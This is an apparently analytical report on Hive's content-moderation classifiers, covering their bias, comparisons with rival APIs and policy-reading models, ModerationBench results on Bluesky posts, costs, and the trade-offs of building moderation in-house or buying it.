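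For speech, Hive compared its transcription with leading cloud services on several public datasets, each with about ten hours of English in varying accents and audio quality. Hive reported lower word error rates, meaning fewer wrong, missing or added words relative to the length of the correct transcript. It did not break the results down by accent. The comparison also covered only transcription, so it doesn't show how often a transcription error changes the severity level.

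No independent test of Hive's text or audio moderation appears to have been published. Hive's *Clear Winner* (2024) promotes an independent study by University of Chicago researchers, but that study tested a separate product for detecting AI-generated images.

### Bias

A classifier can treat groups unequally in two ways. It can apply the same definition to both groups but make more mistakes about one, for example by flagging harmless photos of people with dark skin more often than those of people with light skin. Or the definition of what to flag can treat the groups differently, in which case even a classifier that made no mistakes would give unequal results.

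Hive has published little about whether its classifiers treat groups of people differently. In its June 2022 update, it wrote that it had corrected "interesting biases" in its classifiers, but the examples were recurring mistakes about objects. The model had classified studio microphones as guns and acne cream as sexual fluids.

Hive fixed these mistakes partly through active learning, in which a company picks the most useful examples for people to label. In 2020, Hive described choosing images that the existing model scored between 0.4 and 0.6. That helps with borderline images but would miss high-confidence mistakes, probably including the scarred back.

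Hive's moderation classifiers appear to have no published error rates by skin tone, gender, dialect or accent. Singh and colleagues did not compare these groups. Outside researchers have audited other companies' text APIs for bias, and *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) covers five of them. Without similar tests of Hive, there is no good basis for saying whether its classifiers treat these groups fairly.

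Unequal definitions are much easier to find, because Hive publishes them. For example, women's nipples make a picture explicit, but men's do not. A woman's bare breasts also count as yes_female_nudity, while yes_male_nudity requires genitals or buttocks. The cleavage class excludes men.

These differences affect how platforms moderate content. Bluesky's rules use yes_female_nudity but not yes_male_shirtless, so a topless woman can be labeled when a topless man is not. Many platforms have similar policies and may want this result. A platform that wants to treat bare chests alike can't do so just by changing its threshold for yes_female_nudity, because that class covers genitals as well as breasts.

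The definitions also require the classifier to judge gender from appearance. Hive says its definition of male nudity also applies to transgender people, but its definition of female nudity has no such note. Hive doesn't explain how to classify the bare chest of a transgender or non-binary person. The two kinds of bias can combine, because a classifier that misjudges someone's gender may also apply the wrong standard to their body.

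In text, Hive puts reclaimed slurs at level 1 of the hate head and other slurs at level 3. This should protect people who use a slur about themselves or their own group. But the classifier has to distinguish the two using only the message, which may not reveal who is speaking. If it misclassifies a reclaimed slur, it scores the message at level 3 instead of level 1, and members of the group are most likely to be affected. Hive doesn't report how often this happens.

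Speakers of some languages also get less protection. The hate head does not support 11 of Hive's 31 languages, and the violence head is still in beta for 13. Hive says it trains its language models separately to capture cultural differences, but it does not publish error rates for each language.

An outside researcher could test for unequal error rates by running harmless content from two groups through the API and comparing how often the classifier flags it. If the true rates were 3% and 6%, the researcher would need about 750 examples from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hive allows developers 100 requests a day by default, so a single comparison would take 15 days.

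## Hive compared with in-house moderation and rival vendors

Most of Hive's rivals, including the big cloud companies and specialists such as Sightengine, sell the same kind of product, a classifier with fixed categories. The main technical alternative is a model that applies a policy written in ordinary language. A platform can rent such a model or run one on its own servers.

### What the vendors offer

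Hive's *Documentation* lists more types of media and more ways to adapt the results than OpenAI's *Moderation*. The table gives 2024 prices for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's text services, as listed in *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025). All three companies also sell image classifiers. Musubi's PolicyLM-1.7B is a policy-reading model that platforms can download.

| Service | Media | Output | Price or contract | Room for custom policy |
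|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | Images, video, text, audio | Scores from 0 to 1 for images, levels from 0 to 3 for text and speech | Annual contract for the image and text classifiers | Thresholds, word lists, custom-trained classifiers, written prompts |
| OpenAI | Text, images | A flag and a score from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories | Free | Thresholds on fixed categories |
| Amazon Comprehend | Text | Confidence scores | $0.0001 per 100 characters (2024) | Thresholds on fixed categories |
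| Google Natural Language | Text | Confidence scores | $0.0005 per 100 characters (2024) | Thresholds on fixed categories |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | Text | Confidence scores | $0.40 per 1,000 calls (2024) | Thresholds on fixed categories |
| PolicyLM-1.7B | Text | A score from 0 to 1 for each category | Free to download, but the platform pays for hardware | Written policy |

At those prices, checking a million 300-character comments would cost $300 with Amazon, $400 with Microsoft and $1,500 with Google. A platform needs a quote from Hive before it can compare Hive's price with these.

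OpenAI's service is free, but only six of its 13 categories cover images. Hate and harassment cover only text, so a photo of a swastika gets a hate score of 0. A separate field in the response shows which categories the model checked. Hive's image classifier covers Nazi symbols, and its text API returns −1 instead of 0 for categories it didn't check.

OpenAI's categories are much broader than Hive's. In OpenAI's own example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence. OpenAI has no separate class for guns, corpses or blood that a platform could use to narrow the result.

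### An audit of five text APIs

Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five text APIs between March and August 2024. They tested the four rivals in the table and Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, but not Hive.

The researchers used four datasets, each split evenly between hateful and harmless text. They measured over-moderation as the share of harmless text that an API flagged, and under-moderation as the share of hateful text that it missed. The table shows results for two of the datasets. Civil Comments contains longer comments with explicit hate, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implied hate.

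| API | Civil Comments: harmless text flagged | Civil Comments: hateful text missed | SBIC: harmless text flagged | SBIC: hateful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |

Amazon had the best balance of errors on both datasets. Google missed very little explicit hate, but only because it also flagged most of the harmless comments. In one test with 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, Google flagged 385, including at least 185 of the harmless ones.

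To find out why, the researchers swapped the names of groups in neutral sentences and estimated how much each word contributed to a score. The APIs often relied on identity terms such as "black", which helps explain why they flagged posts that objected to hate speech or reclaimed slurs, and missed hateful posts that named no group.

The choice of threshold probably caused some of the errors. OpenAI's API ranked hateful SBIC posts above harmless ones 81% of the time, but classified only 67% of posts correctly at the threshold used.

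Hive reports recall of about 93% and a false positive rate of 3%, which would beat Amazon's results, but these figures cover only the most severe hate speech and come from Hive's own data. Researchers could run the same audit on Hive, since the method only requires sending text and recording scores. But five million queries would take 137 years at Hive's default limit of 100 requests a day.

### Models that read a written policy

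A fixed classifier learns its definitions during training. A platform that disagrees with a definition can change the threshold, combine classes, or have someone train a new classifier. A policy-reading model receives the platform's rules along with each post, so the platform can change a rule by editing a sentence.

Hive's swimwear exception, for example, needed two classes, each with its own threshold, and still treated men and women differently. A platform could instead write a policy such as "allow swimwear on anyone, but flag lingerie", with exceptions for film stills or historical photographs, two kinds of image that Bluesky labelled by mistake. But the model has to process the policy again for every post, and may misapply it.

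Customers can write their own prompts for Hive's vision-language model (VLM) and use them in the Moderation Dashboard. They can also train custom image and text classifiers on their own data. A platform can therefore write its own policy without leaving Hive. However, Hive's published test compares the VLM only with Llama 3.2.

General models like this generate answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which can take seconds, too long for live chat. A newer type, called a decision model, only scores a set of predefined answers.

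PolicyLM-1.7B is a decision model with 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Musubi released it in October 2026 with ROOST, a non-profit that distributes open safety tools. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) reports that the model scores a message against several categories in one pass. *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, puts the time at under 50 milliseconds.

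A platform sets it up as it would an earlier version, Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B*, by entering category names with a short rule for each. The model then returns a probability for every category. The launch post by Ponak and colleagues gives no error rates for the new version, so a platform would need to test it on its own messages.

PolicyLM's closest rival is CoPE, a family of models from Zentropi. *CoPE* (2025) describes a nine-billion-parameter version that runs on a single consumer graphics card and matched or beat much larger models across seven types of harm. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) introduces the latest version, which can answer many policy questions in one pass for roughly the cost of answering one.

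Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) compares how closely models follow a customer's criteria. Zentropi's own model, CoPE-B-S1, scored 0.766, almost the same as OpenAI's much more expensive GPT-5.4 at 0.777. Meta's Llama Guard 4, a safety model trained on a fixed list of harms, scored 0.045. Zentropi was benchmarking its own product, but the Llama Guard result fits independent evidence from Bluesky.

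### ModerationBench

Majumdar and colleagues built ModerationBench to test whether general models can apply a real platform's policy. It contains 4,000 Bluesky posts, split equally among random posts, posts Bluesky had labelled, unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. The researchers judged every post by hand, much as in the Bluesky audit.

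The models received up to three kinds of instruction: short definitions of Bluesky's labels, its community guidelines, and detailed rules about what each label covers. Bluesky doesn't publish detailed rules for its moderators. For the labels that Bluesky automates, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude to turn Hive's written class definitions into policy. The models were therefore partly applying Hive's definitions without using its classifier.

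The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. With the complete policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached an F1 of 0.60 on random posts, while the researchers report 0.22 for Bluesky's deployed system.

That comparison overstates the gap. The benchmark's description of the random posts matches the audit by Singh and colleagues, in which Bluesky had labelled six of the 27 harmful posts. Bluesky's F1 should therefore be 0.36, but the results tables list a recall of 0.12 and a flagging rate of 0.3%.

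The percentages in those tables fit a smaller set of 988 posts, in which Bluesky had labelled three of the 24 harmful ones. Twelve posts seem to be missing, including three that Bluesky had caught. Three out of 24 gives a recall of 0.125 and an F1 of 0.22.

Gemini found 16 of the 24 harmful posts and wrongly flagged 13 others. Assuming it flagged none of the nine harmless missing posts, its F1 on the full set would be 0.64 if it had caught the three harmful ones and 0.57 if it had missed them. Those scores are 1.6 to 1.8 times Bluesky's 0.36, rather than nearly three times.

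The next table applies each system's results to a million posts, 27,000 of them harmful. It uses results from the full set for Bluesky and from the smaller set for the models.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmful posts found | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 18,100 | 14,800 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 18,100 | 25,000 |
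| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 16,700 | 21,300 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 15,700 | 34,900 |

Gemini would find about 12,100 more harmful posts than Bluesky, but would also wrongly flag 14,800 posts. That could be better than Bluesky's result if a flag sends the post to a moderator, and worse if it hides the post automatically. Bluesky's count of zero wrong labels is partly luck, since it comes from only six labelled posts. If 96% of Bluesky's labels were right, as in the audit's weighted estimate for automated labels, it would wrongly label about 250 posts.

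The estimates for Gemini are also rough. It found 16 of 24 harmful posts, so its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 82%.

The benchmark also doesn't show that Gemini is better than Hive's classifier, because 17 of the 27 harmful posts were in categories, such as rudeness, that Bluesky leaves mostly to people. Even if Hive's classifier and Bluesky's rules had caught the other 10 with no false positives, recall would have been only 37% and F1 only 0.54. Much of Gemini's advantage may come from checking text that Bluesky doesn't check automatically. A direct comparison would require running Hive's image and text classifiers and its VLM on the same posts.

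Models trained specifically for safety did worse. With Bluesky's policy, Llama Guard 4 reached an F1 of 0.24, while the general model Meta built it from reached 0.44. Mistral AI's small safety model, Shieldstral, flagged 34% of Bluesky's random posts, and only 7% of those flags were right. *Introducing Shieldstral* claims that the model outperforms others up to seven times its size.

Models can also apply the same policy differently. Qwen often chose "porn" where Gemma chose "sexual", the milder label on Bluesky. When the researchers asked the models to quote the rules behind their decisions on posts Bluesky had labelled, Gemma cited only half of the policy's 177 rules. A platform that adds an exception to its policy should therefore check that the model applies it.

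### Speed and cost

With Bluesky's complete policy, Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts with images a minute on a single H200, a data-centre chip. Without the guidelines and detailed rules, it processed about 61. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts from March to December 2025, or about 3.7 million a day. Checking that many a day would take about 53 of these chips if every post had an image, or about 38 if all were text only, with no spare capacity for busy periods.

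Renting a frontier model avoids buying chips but is expensive at high volume. Running the 4,000 posts with the complete policy cost $40.68 on Gemini, or about one cent a post, and $62.65 on GPT-5.6 Terra. At Bluesky's volume, Gemini would cost about $38,000 a day.

The researchers also tried showing the models past moderation decisions instead of detailed rules. Gemini did about as well, with an F1 of 0.59, but cost 2.7 times as much to run. Gemma slowed to about ten posts a minute.

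Small models could make it much less expensive to check posts against a written policy. Bluesky's policy is 3,014 words long, or roughly 4,000 tokens, so checking a million text posts with the policy attached to each would take about 4.1 billion tokens. At the prices Zentropi lists, that would cost about $41 with CoPE-B-S1 and about $10,000 with GPT-5.4, before any discount for repeating the same policy. At $41 per million posts, a platform could afford to check every message, if the small model applies the policy well enough.

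Human review could cost more than the software. Based on Gemini's results, a platform with Bluesky's volume would get about 122,000 flags a day. Reviewing each one for 30 seconds would take moderators about 1,000 hours a day.

### Building in-house or buying

The best argument for buying from Hive is that a platform gets a working system quickly, without collecting and labeling millions of images. It gets detailed classes for images, as well as moderation for video and audio, which ModerationBench didn't test. Hive's dashboard handles review queues and appeals, which the platform would otherwise have to build tools for. Bluesky uses Hive's scores and a short set of rules to label pornography quickly and precisely.

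The need to detect child sexual abuse material is an even stronger reason to buy. A platform couldn't easily build a substitute for the Thorn technology that Hive provides, because it would need illegal images to train and test one.

The best argument for building in-house is control. A platform can write a policy that fits its users, test a change on its own posts the same day, and keep using a working model for as long as it likes. A vendor may replace the model that a platform's rules depend on. OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading its moderation model, so customers who rely on the scores may have to recalibrate their thresholds. Hive's customers would have to do the same if a new version scored images differently, and a threshold as high as Bluesky's 0.98 leaves little room for scores to shift.

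A platform that rents a general model also depends on the provider's rules about harmful content. Because of such rules, Gemini refused to process up to 0.7% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled. None of the open models refused any. The platform needs to send refused posts to a moderator, since they are probably more likely than most to be harmful.

In-house systems also have a privacy advantage, especially for private messages, because a platform with its own model doesn't have to send users' messages to another company. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this means accepting worse results. It compared three open models, each small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, with four proprietary ones on Bluesky text posts that were rude, intolerant or threatening.

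The open models caught 81% to 97% of the harmful posts and passed 91% to 100% of the harmless ones. The proprietary models caught 72% to 98% and passed 93% to 99%. Platforms can therefore protect privacy without losing much accuracy on text. But a model that passes 91% of harmless posts flags the other 9%, which would produce far too many false alarms on a platform where harmful posts are rare.

Cost depends on a platform's scale and staff. Some open models, such as PolicyLM, have no licence fee, but someone still has to run the servers, write the policy, measure errors and respond when the system fails. A small platform may spend more on one engineer than on a vendor's contract. A large platform can spread that salary over billions of posts and has enough moderation decisions of its own to test a model properly.

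Many platforms will end up combining in-house systems with outside tools. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes the system that the video-generation company Runway built for live video. It checks frames in under half a second, stops the stream if it finds a problem, and checks the finished video again before the user can download or share it. Runway designed the process around its own product but used a CoPE model instead of training one from scratch. Bluesky similarly wrote its own rules and bought the scores.

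A platform can also run a cheap classifier on every post and send only the uncertain ones to a larger model, which is one of the set-ups in the guide from ROOST and Musubi. If the classifier sent 5% of a million posts to Gemini, Gemini would cost about $500 instead of $10,000. This would suit images that fall just below a Hive threshold, like the underwear photos that scored about 0.90 and that Bluesky missed. It wouldn't help with harmful posts that the classifier scores near zero, because the larger model would never receive them.
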